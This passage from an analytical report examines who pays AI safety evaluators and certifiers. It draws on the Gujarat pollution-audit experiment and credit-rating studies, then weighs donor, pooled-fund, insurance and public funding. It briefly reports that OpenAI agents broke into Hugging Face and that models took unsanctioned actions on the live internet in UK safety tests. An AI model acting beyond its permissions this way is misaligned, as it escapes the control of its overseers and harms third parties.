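Heavier penalties raise L, but only up to a point, since a firm can't lose more than it has. Suppose the worst outcome for a small certifier is closure, so that L equals the value of the whole firm. If one client accounts for a share s of that value, then V is s times L, and the inequality reduces to s > p. A firm that owes 40% of its value to one client would gain from a false pass unless the chance of discovery was above 40%, however large the fine on paper. (Criminal liability and the loss of a personal licence can push L higher, because they follow the individual after the firm has closed.)

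### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the most direct test of the client-pays model, a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water emissions, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

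The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The researchers inferred from this gap that many auditors were skipping some of the measurements.

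The study covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their auditors. For the other 233, which the researchers picked at random, several things changed together:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
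- Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without announcing the visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat tests earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the control plants, where the auditors had no warning that anyone might check. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual pollution in both groups. The percentages below are rounded and derived from the researchers' estimates across all pollutants.

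| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Random assignment, central payment and repeat testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to repeat tests | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The false reports had a pattern that honest error would not produce. For particulates, the dust and soot from boilers, auditors in the control group reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit. The repeat tests found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit.

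Some audit firms worked in both the treatment and control groups at once. Comparing reports within each firm, Duflo and colleagues found that those on treatment plants were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit than those on control plants. So the reform changed how the same firms reported, and did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants than at the control plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

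The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator seldom ordered closure or cut off the power when a plant was slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70% of cases where the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed plants' behavior where the regulator was ready to act on them.

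The treatment plants received all the changes as one package, so the experiment cannot show which part worked. Random assignment lowered V in the inequality by taking away the plant's power to reward a lenient auditor. Repeat testing raised p, and the higher fee raised L by giving auditors more to lose if the regulator struck them off. The sample was too small to test each change separately, and some would probably have failed alone. Plants could have kept shopping for an easy auditor if payment had been central but auditors had not been assigned, and auditors could have taken the higher fee without auditing more honestly if there had been no repeat tests.

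Reported pollution at plants in the treatment group jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began, which hints that this part of the package had its own effect. But the researchers did not randomise that change, so they had to assume that nothing else changed at the same time. The Gujarat experiment is therefore good evidence for the whole package, but it does not show that moving the fee to a neutral payer would have been enough, or that repeat testing would have worked while plants still chose their auditors.

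### What credit ratings add

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but later began charging the issuer, the company that borrows the money. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974, so for about four years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P until July 1974, when S&P began to charge issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain the rise.

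This result alone doesn't prove bias, since S&P might have been too strict while investors were paying. The version published the following year gives stronger evidence, because Jiang and colleagues (2012) found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the conflict of interest was greatest. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. It saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. This bias is modest, much smaller than the false reporting in Gujarat.

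The bias has also persisted despite attempts to punish it. Herpfer and Maturana (2025), in *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, studied loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. The rate moves in steps, so only some downgrades cost the borrower money. Under one loan to Disney, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost nothing, but a downgrade to A- could have cost Disney, the rating agency's own client, about $225,000 a year.

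The rating agencies were less likely to downgrade a client when the downgrade would cost the client more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost was associated with a 26% fall in the chance of a downgrade in any quarter. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also held after a crash in commodity prices, when the affected companies could hardly have hidden their troubles.

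In the meantime, both S&P and Moody's had reached large settlements with the US government over inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, and had renewed their commitments to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements weakened the pattern, which was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. The most likely explanation is that the agencies thought p, the chance of anyone proving that a particular downgrade should have come sooner, was close to zero, so even a large L had little effect.

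The effect of competition is less clear. In the median industry, Fitch, the third large agency, issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* to study how S&P and Moody's responded. Where Fitch had a larger share, its rivals' ratings were higher. In one estimate, a typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step rise, such as from A- to A, for about one firm in five.

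The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Where Fitch's share was low, companies rated below investment grade (the level that many pension funds require) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies, compared with 2.2 times where its share was high. Becker and Milbourn suggest that competition reduces the future profits from a good reputation, so an agency has less to lose by damaging its reputation now.

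Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. There is also contrary evidence from insurance, where, according to work that Becker and Milbourn cite, ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market with only one agency. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's worry about a "race to the bottom" is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it is disputed. There is stronger evidence that fees influence ratings.

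### The case for letting clients pay

Defenders of client payment argue first that certifiers need to protect their reputations. A certificate is worth buying only if other people believe it, so a certifier that sells false passes makes its own certificates worthless. Covitz and Harrison (2004) provide the main evidence for this view in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Rating Agencies with Market Anticipation*. They matched about 2,000 rating changes with bond prices to see how far the market had anticipated each downgrade. If agencies held back bad news to please their clients, prices would tend to fall well before the rating did. Covitz and Harrison concluded that concern for reputation dominated and that conflicts of interest had no important influence.

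Their data come from 1997 to 2002, when Fitch was only starting to gain market share. Herpfer and Maturana studied a later period and used a more precise measure of what each client had at stake. Both findings can be right, because concern for reputation may keep most ratings honest while an agency still hesitates to issue a downgrade that would hurt a valuable client, which is when readers most need the certifier to be firm.

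The Progressive Policy Institute, a US think tank, defends having issuers pay for ratings, arguing that this gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even in the crisis, better-rated mortgage securities defaulted less often than worse-rated ones. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but not that they rated them at the right level, since raising every rating by two steps would leave the order unchanged. A safety certificate usually has a single pass mark, so a certifier could rank five models correctly and still be wrong to pass all five.

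Repeated dealing is another argument for client payment, though it supports long appointments more than it supports letting the client make them. A certifier that returns every year learns how the client's systems work and where its staff tend to cut corners, which a newcomer would have to learn again at the client's expense. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor has much to learn about a client, as in financial auditing, a reformed system might assign auditors for longer than a year. A long relationship that the client can end at any time has the opposite effect on the inequality, because V grows with every year of business the certifier hopes for.

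Developers may also be better than officials at finding the right expert. In Stein and colleagues' comparison of auditor types, companies that choose their own auditors can draw on a flexible market, while public tendering is slower and more rigid. Speed and flexibility matter because the tests in this field change every few months. But expertise is still available when someone else pays. In Gujarat, more audit firms applied for the centrally paid work than the researchers could use, and several did centrally paid and company-paid audits at the same time.

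The lack of another payer is harder to answer. It is difficult to charge readers for a published rating because anyone can read it for free. Becker and Milbourn repeat the observation that rating agencies began charging issuers at about the time cheap photocopying spread, when investors could easily share ratings. The problem is worse for published AI evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy has helped to fill the gap but is too small and unpredictable to support the field. If nobody else will pay, the only alternative to a client-paid assessment may be no assessment.

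Changing who pays does not guarantee a neutral certifier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings lean towards what investors want when investors pay for them, although scrutiny from a sophisticated group of investors reduces the bias. Payment by the assessed company is therefore defensible where no better arrangement exists, but the evidence does not support treating it as harmless or relying on reputation to contain the conflict of interest.

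### Where clients are few and large

The clearest difference between these industries and frontier AI is the number of clients. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year, so one plant was about 7% of a full workload. Rating agencies have thousands of issuers as clients. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) names just two customers for AI safety auditing, OpenAI and Anthropic. An evaluator with four equal clients depends on each for 25% of its income. If the worst penalty it faces is closure, giving a false pass to keep a client makes financial sense unless the chance of discovery is above 25%. By this measure, the pressure on evaluators should be greater in AI than in either of the older industries.

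A shortage of certifiers can also strengthen their position. If only three or four firms can test a frontier model properly, a developer that dismisses one has few alternatives and may have to explain the dismissal publicly. Its threat to leave is therefore less believable, and V is smaller. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent US experience shows concentration is not enough without a regulator. The advantage would also shrink as more firms enter the market, which the accord's hiring deadline may encourage.

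The chance that someone will discover a certifier's mistake varies more in AI than in the older cases. In Gujarat the median repeat test came ten days after the audit and measured the same pollutant at the same spot. With a bond, it may take ten or twenty years to find out whether the rating was right. Once a developer releases an AI model, thousands of outsiders can probe it, and within days they may find a flaw that the certifier missed. But if the certifier approved a data centre's security or a model used only in-house, outsiders may never learn that the approval was wrong. A client-paid certificate deserves more trust when it covers things that other people can test.

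AI safety also has no agreed equivalent of the legal limit for soot. When two evaluators disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon, both may have reasonable arguments, and a lenient judgment is hard to tell from an honest one. This lowers p again and makes Gujarat's pay for accuracy hard to copy, since that scheme needed a second reading that everyone would accept as correct.

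The size of the bias in these studies is therefore a poor guide to its likely size in AI. A fifth of a rating category and a 29% rate of false reports came from very different markets, with different prices and chances of detection. The direction of the bias is more reliable, because in each study the error favoured the paying client, and in ratings it was greatest where the client mattered most to the agency.

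### What to ask about fees

To judge a particular certifier, a reader needs a few facts about its contracts. Certifiers can easily state most of these, and those that can't disclose exact fees can usually give a range.

The first figure to check is the share of the certifier's income that comes from its largest client. It should include the client's subsidiaries and every kind of work, and should cover the coming year as well as the last one, because the conflict concerns future business. No study establishes a safe percentage. A certifier that gets 5% of its income from one client can afford to lose that client, but one that gets 60% would have to dismiss staff, and its managers will know this when they read a draft report.

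The length of the contract matters because the pressure on the certifier rises as renewal approaches. A certifier with a fixed fee for three years has little reason to fear losing the developer's business in the first year, but a good deal by the third. Judging this pressure requires knowing when the contract ends and when the next report is due. If the developer will decide on renewal a month after it receives the report, a long contract offers less protection than it seems to.

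The certifier's independence also depends on who can end the contract, on what grounds and with how much notice. If the developer can cancel a three-year agreement at 30 days' notice, the certifier is assured of only 30 days' work. In the Gujarat experiment, plants in the treatment group could not dismiss their auditors. A private contract can provide some of this protection, for example by allowing dismissal only for a stated breach, or by requiring the developer to pay the remaining fees and announce the dismissal. The contract should also cover access to the model, since a developer can keep paying the certifier but stop the evaluation by closing the certifier's account.

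A certifier can earn far more from selling a developer other services than from assessing it. Suppose a consultancy earns $1 million from evaluating a developer and $10 million from helping it sell software to banks. A harsh evaluation would put $11 million at risk, although the evaluation contract is worth only $1 million. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act severely restricted the other services that US auditors could sell to the companies they audit. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says that this part of the law seems to be working, but that income from services other than ratings still creates conflicts at the rating agencies. For an AI certifier, the useful figure is its total income from the developer, split between assessment and everything else.

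Comparing the fee with the cost of the work is also useful. Low prices were an early sign of trouble in Gujarat, where plants were paying little more than half of what a proper audit cost. Outsiders may not know what a thorough evaluation of a frontier model should cost, but they can ask how many people worked on it and for how long. Three people working for a week could do little more than read the developer's own test results.

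Finally, it matters who controls publication. S&P and Moody's rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a poor rating by refusing to pay for it. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with complex products such as mortgage securities, whose issuers can prevent a rating by withholding the information the agency needs. AI developers are closer to the issuers of complex products, because they decide who gets deep access to their models. A developer could commission assessments from three certifiers and publish only the most favourable, which would mislead the public even if all three certifiers were honest. The certifier should be able to say whether it may publish without the developer's consent, what the developer may remove, and whether anyone announces an assessment before its results are known. The developer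 should be able to list every assessment it has commissioned, including unpublished ones.

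## Money from donors, pooled funds, insurers and the state

Some AI evaluators take no client fees. METR is funded mainly by donations, and various writers have proposed paying for assessments through industry funds, compulsory insurance or public money. Each arrangement gives someone other than the assessed developer at least some of the power to cut off funding, but that person or body may also gain when AI companies do well.

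### Where the donations come from

METR names its main supporters on its website. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. Later donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK government's AI Security Institute. METR also receives grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and money from Longview Philanthropy, which pools gifts from many donors. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

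METR's funding page has no equivalent rule for investors, and two of the donors it lists are connected to early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Eric Schmidt, whose family foundation is Schmidt Sciences, also took part. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists Tallinn as the source of a 2025 SFF grant to METR, made up of $120,000 plus $428,000 that includes matching funds. METR has therefore assessed a company in which at least two people behind its donations had invested. Anthropic's announcement shows only that they invested in 2021, and they may have sold shares since. The funding page gives no amounts, so readers can't tell from it how much METR depends on either donor.

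Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is also linked to Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic's 2021 round. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, have provided most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient itself is not among the investors that Anthropic named, and it is not on METR's list of donors.

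In November 2025 Coefficient gave about $36.6 million to Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist worked with two METR researchers at OpenAI's premises for six days. The documented investment held by the grant's backers is in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, which gave Redwood no obvious reason to treat OpenAI leniently. This investment would matter more if Redwood investigated Anthropic.

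GovAI, a research institute on AI policy, has similar connections, although it isn't an evaluator. GovAI says most of its funding has come from Coefficient, which it lists under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its other main funders include SFF and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which also invested in Anthropic in 2021. A reader who saw only GovAI's rule against accepting donations from for-profit organisations would miss all three links.

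Policies differ a good deal between organisations. In March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from those companies' employees. METR told Transformer that it had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. (Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

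Published donor lists may also be incomplete. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed, for information that includes funding and relationships with AI companies. Evaluators can easily justify keeping details of a developer's unreleased model secret, but it is harder to see why they would need to hide a major donor from people who rely on their reports.

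### Does a charity in between remove the conflict?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators inside AI companies. He mapped the ties between companies, donors and evaluators, and found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund many of the evaluators. Staff also move between the companies, donors and evaluators. The head of one member organisation, Guidelight, had worked for both OpenAI and Longview.

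Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on a charity funded by oil money. He also uses a test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy, under which a conflict exists if a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. His argument is about the structure and how it looks, and he says explicitly that individual intentions are irrelevant.

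This argument is hard to rebut as a point about independence in appearance, because a charity's legal status does not change what its donors own. But a map of connections draws the same line for a donor who provides 1% of an evaluator's budget as for one who provides 90%. The oil comparison is also inexact, because BP could direct a corporate foundation to serve BP's interests, while Tallinn and Moskovitz give away personal wealth and may care more about AI safety than about their returns. They could reply that Anthropic would have found other investors, and that any profits can now pay for safety work.

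Bak-Coleman expected people to object that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Moskovitz reportedly moved $500 million of his Anthropic stake into one in November 2025. Longterm Wiki, which compiles secondary estimates, puts the whole stake at $3 billion to $9 billion at Anthropic's January 2026 valuation, so the transfer probably covered only a small part. A transfer stops the donor from profiting personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still rises and falls with Anthropic's value, and its next grant to an evaluator may too.

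Coefficient and METR had defended donor funding before he wrote. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith in an interview published in September that organisations like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, because governments move too slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he added. METR says that independent funding lets it choose the most promising research and helps keep that research accurate. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, points to the cost of staff. METR competes with AI companies for researchers, and she says in *Quick takes* that fundraising limits how many it can hire.

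Berger is probably right that much of this work would not have happened otherwise. That is a good reason to accept money from connected donors, but the connection remains. An evaluator that takes the money can publish the amount, limit any one donor's share, and ask for several years' funding in advance.

The connection is likely to grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer valued those pledges at about $38 billion when Anthropic was worth $380 billion, assuming that each founder held 1.8% of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's valuation had reached $965 billion by June, which would make the same pledges worth about $97 billion. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-founded Open Philanthropy, has written that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the non-profits that might review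 the company.

METR's rule would exclude a gift from an Anthropic engineer. It might not exclude the same engineer's money if it came through a pooled charitable fund, because the fund's managers, not the engineer, would choose the recipients. Coefficient now invites outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year to contribute to funds for particular causes, including AI safety. An evaluator that wants to exclude such money will have to ask these funds where their money comes from.

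### How to count indirect exposure

A simple calculation gives some idea of how much a donor's investments matter. Take each donor's share of the certifier's income, multiply it by the share of that donor's wealth held in AI companies, and add up the results:

> indirect exposure = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + s₃w₃ + …

Here s is the donor's share of the certifier's income and w is the share of the donor's wealth in AI companies. For a developer that pays directly, w is 100%, so a certifier with no income except client fees scores 100%. Suppose an evaluator has an income of $10 million from four sources:

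| Source | Share of income (s) | Share of wealth in AI companies (w) | Exposure (s × w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology investor | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Family foundation | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| University grant | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Government contract | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 23% |

The same calculation applies to a single developer. If half of the technology investor's AI holdings were in the company being assessed, and the foundation held no shares in it, the evaluator's exposure to that company would be 10%.

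The result also gives a rough forecast of the evaluator's income. If donors give away a fixed proportion of their wealth, that income will fall by the evaluator's exposure multiplied by the fall in AI share prices. With an exposure of 23%, a 60% crash would cost this evaluator about 14% of its income. TNW argues more generally that scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth, so funding for it could shrink just when a struggling industry is cutting corners.

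Real figures are hard to find, so this calculation relies on weak inputs. Longterm Wiki estimates Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic at 0.8% to 2.5%, and Transformer's comparison implies that his estimated wealth was about $10 billion in March. If that figure left out the Anthropic stake, and the stake has not been diluted, Anthropic would account for 44% to 71% of his wealth at the June valuation. An evaluator that got 80% of its income from him would then have an exposure to Anthropic of 35% to 57%, which is high even at the bottom of the range.

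A reader can at least set an upper limit on METR's exposure through one grant, the $548,000 from SFF. If METR's annual income were $10 million (a round number for illustration), Tallinn's share of it would be about 5.5%. METR's exposure through that grant couldn't exceed this share, even if Tallinn had invested everything he owned in AI.

The measure gives the same score to a sole donor with a tenth of their wealth in AI and to a donor who provides a tenth of the evaluator's income and has all their wealth in AI. The first could close the evaluator but has only a modest financial motive, while the second has a strong motive but little power. Looking at s and w separately, as well as at their product, shows this difference. Percentages of wealth can also understate a motive, since 5% of a $20 billion fortune is still $1 billion.

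The measure ignores future donors, although an evaluator that hopes for a large gift next year has a reason to avoid offending the donor now. It also ignores how donors choose whom to support. Some critics told Transformer or wrote elsewhere that donors from the AI industry would favour groups whose work doesn't threaten it. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Her claim is unproven and she has a stake in it. Still, donors can shape a field without pressing anyone to change a report if they consistently fund people who already share their outlook. An evaluator with an exposure of zero could have been chosen this way.

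### Free access and computing credits

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for use of their models. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens.

These credits are income in kind, because the evaluator would otherwise have to pay for them or do less work. If an evaluator receives $10 million in donations and uses free tokens that would have cost $2 million, its real income is $12 million and developers provide 17% of it. The exposure calculation should include the credits with w at 100%, valued at what the evaluator would have paid elsewhere, which may be far more than the tokens cost the developer.

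How the evaluator uses the tokens also matters. A financial auditor doesn't pay to read a client's accounts, and an evaluator shouldn't have to pay to run the model it is testing. Tokens used for testing are closer to evidence than to a gift. But if the evaluator's engineers use free tokens to write software for unrelated projects, the developer is subsidising the evaluator's general costs. The evaluator could buy those tokens at the normal price, or at least report the two uses separately.

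Credits are easier to withdraw than a grant, which a charity usually commits for a year or more. Losing access to an unreleased model is even worse for the evaluator, because no other supplier or donor can provide it. The contract should therefore fix the level of access for the whole assessment.

### A common fund paid for by developers

In a July 2025 article for Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large US company pays for its financial audit.

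An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve evaluation methods, and rotate assessors after a set period with one company. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to start the fund with money from its members. They point to the Forum's existing AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran at first.

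The fund would greatly weaken the tie between an assessor and any one developer, much as central payment did in the Gujarat experiment. But the Gujarat plants could not opt out of audits, whereas developers would contribute to the fund voluntarily. If five developers paid equal amounts and one left in protest, the fund would lose 20% of its income, and the others might reconsider their own contributions.

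The industry as a whole would keep considerable influence. Developers might disagree about a particular report but all prefer cheap tests or a narrow list of approved methods. The body that writes the qualifications for assessors could exclude the harshest ones without rejecting any of their findings. Koivula and Tlaie say that the non-profit should be independent, but they do not say who could appoint or dismiss its board, and those powers would determine how independent the fund was. A sensible minimum would be a board without a developer majority, and contributions that developers commit for several years whatever the assessors find.

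### Insurers and their own capital

LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that certifiers whom developers select and pay have the wrong incentives, and that licensing them doesn't remove the problem. Its example is the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026 as the successor to the Great American AI Act draft. LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk.

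Suppose an insurer offers a developer $50 million of cover and thinks there is a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. Its expected cost is $500,000 a year, and it might charge $700,000. If the true chance is 4%, the expected cost is $2 million and the insurer will lose $1.3 million a year on average. It therefore has a reason to test the developer's safety measures carefully, and to charge less when they work. A lenient certifier loses money only if someone discovers its mistake and holds it responsible, whereas the insurer has to pay when a claim is made.

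An older example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959 and funded by US car insurers. Its crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Fire insurers also founded the association that still drafts many of the country's fire codes. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites both as evidence that insurers can regulate an industry when lawmakers are slow to act.

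The same report contains most of the evidence against relying on insurers for frontier AI. Specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a single case. An insurer with a $50 million limit pays the same amount whether the damage is $100 million or $5 billion. The difference doesn't affect the premium, so the insurer has no financial reason to reward a safety measure that would reduce the damage from $5 billion to $100 million.

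Many customers may also suffer losses at the same time. Insurers normally rely on most customers not having a fire in the same week, but thousands of companies may use the same AI model and suffer from the same fault. CSIS suggests that the federal government should eventually cover the most extreme losses, as it does for nuclear accidents and terrorism. This might make insurance available, but it would weaken LawAI's argument, because taxpayers' capital would then be at risk instead of the insurer's.

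Many insurers have responded by avoiding the risk. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. One reason is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the safety controls exist. Cyber insurers had the same difficulty. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. CSIS proposes that governments license independent verification organisations to supply the missing information. Insurers would then depend on certifiers, and someone would still have to choose and pay those certifiers.

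### AIUC: certificate and policy from one company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind the AIUC-1 certification, puts the insurance idea into practice. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early employee of Anthropic, and his co-founder, Rajiv Dattani, was METR's chief operating officer. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, reports that AIUC raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic. AIUC had raised $40 million by September 2026, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

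Kvist told Goldman that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". A company whose AI agent passes the tests could get better terms, much as a driver pays less to insure a car with airbags. He also compared AIUC's role to crash testing, which is done by independent bodies rather than by Toyota.

AIUC's certification of AI agents is not fully independent, because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. An outside auditor such as Schellman collects evidence and writes the report, but the customer chooses the auditor. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit ratings that issuers pay for, and notes that the standard does not define "AI agent", which leaves the customer to decide what the certificate covers.

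AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business corrects the incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. How directly it would bear them depends on who pays the claims. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says that, according to media reports, AIUC is not a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner insurer such as Beazley pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may be larger when claims are low. Mindgard hopes to sell its AI testing to AIUC-1's customers, so its account needs to be checked against AIUC's contracts.

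If the account is right, AIUC mainly risks its commission. Suppose it expects $200,000 from a customer in certification fees and commission, of which $50,000 depends on low claims. Refusing the certificate would risk the whole $200,000, while certifying an unsafe agent would risk the $50,000. On these invented figures, AIUC still has an immediate incentive to pass the customer. Its insurance partner offers some protection, because an insurer that kept losing money on certified agents would stop backing the policies, and AIUC would lose that business.

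The crash-test institute avoids this problem because it is funded by insurers who pay claims, and carmakers do not buy their ratings from it. In an AI version, the insurer would choose and pay a separate certifier. AIUC's model is better suited to its present market, where one early customer is the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. A customer-service agent that mistakenly promises refunds will produce small, frequent claims, which soon show whether the certificates are any good. There is no such claims record for a frontier model that might help someone build a weapon, and a $50 million policy would make little difference if the model did help.

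### Public money and levies

A government can pay certifiers and has no shareholders who need a good result. METR already receives some public money, from the UK's AI Security Institute and through its contract with the European AI Office. States can also run their own tests. CSIS notes that the UK institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. A publicly funded body was evidently able to find, and willing to publish, results that embarrassed two leading developers.

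Keeping the necessary staff is difficult. Berger told Smith that the government institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere had struggled to retain people. He has an interest in saying so, since it supports the case for philanthropy, but Barnes describes the same competition for researchers at METR. Civil-service pay scales would make retention harder for governments. A government can partly avoid the problem by paying outside certifiers at market rates and keeping a smaller expert staff to choose them and check their work.

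Political pressure is a more serious objection. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration later used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. A US agency might come under pressure to find fault with Anthropic because of its dispute with the White House, or to approve a favoured rival. Governments also want their own AI industries to grow. In March 2026 Chinese ministries issued guidelines asking insurers to support priority technologies, including AI, and the state-controlled insurer PICC has begun to sell cover for generative AI. An insurer asked to speed up the adoption of AI may be slow to charge for its risks.

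A levy could reduce some of this pressure. The legislature would require every large developer to pay a fixed percentage, perhaps the 0.05% of capital spending that Koivula and Tlaie suggest, into a fund that only certifiers could draw on. A developer could not stop paying in response to a bad report, and ministers would not have to approve the certifiers' budget each year. If five developers each spent $60 billion, the levy would raise $150 million. Revenue would drop if they spent less, so the fund would need reserves for downturns.

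Developers could still lobby to lower the rate, and a government could still appoint compliant people to run the fund. Giving them fixed terms and publishing the reasons for choosing each certifier would make both kinds of interference easier to see. Of these options, a levy with an independent body that assigns certifiers does the most to separate the payment from the result. It is also the only option that needs a new tax, which may explain why evaluators have relied on donations.

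| Source of money | How it reaches the certifier | Who can withdraw it | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
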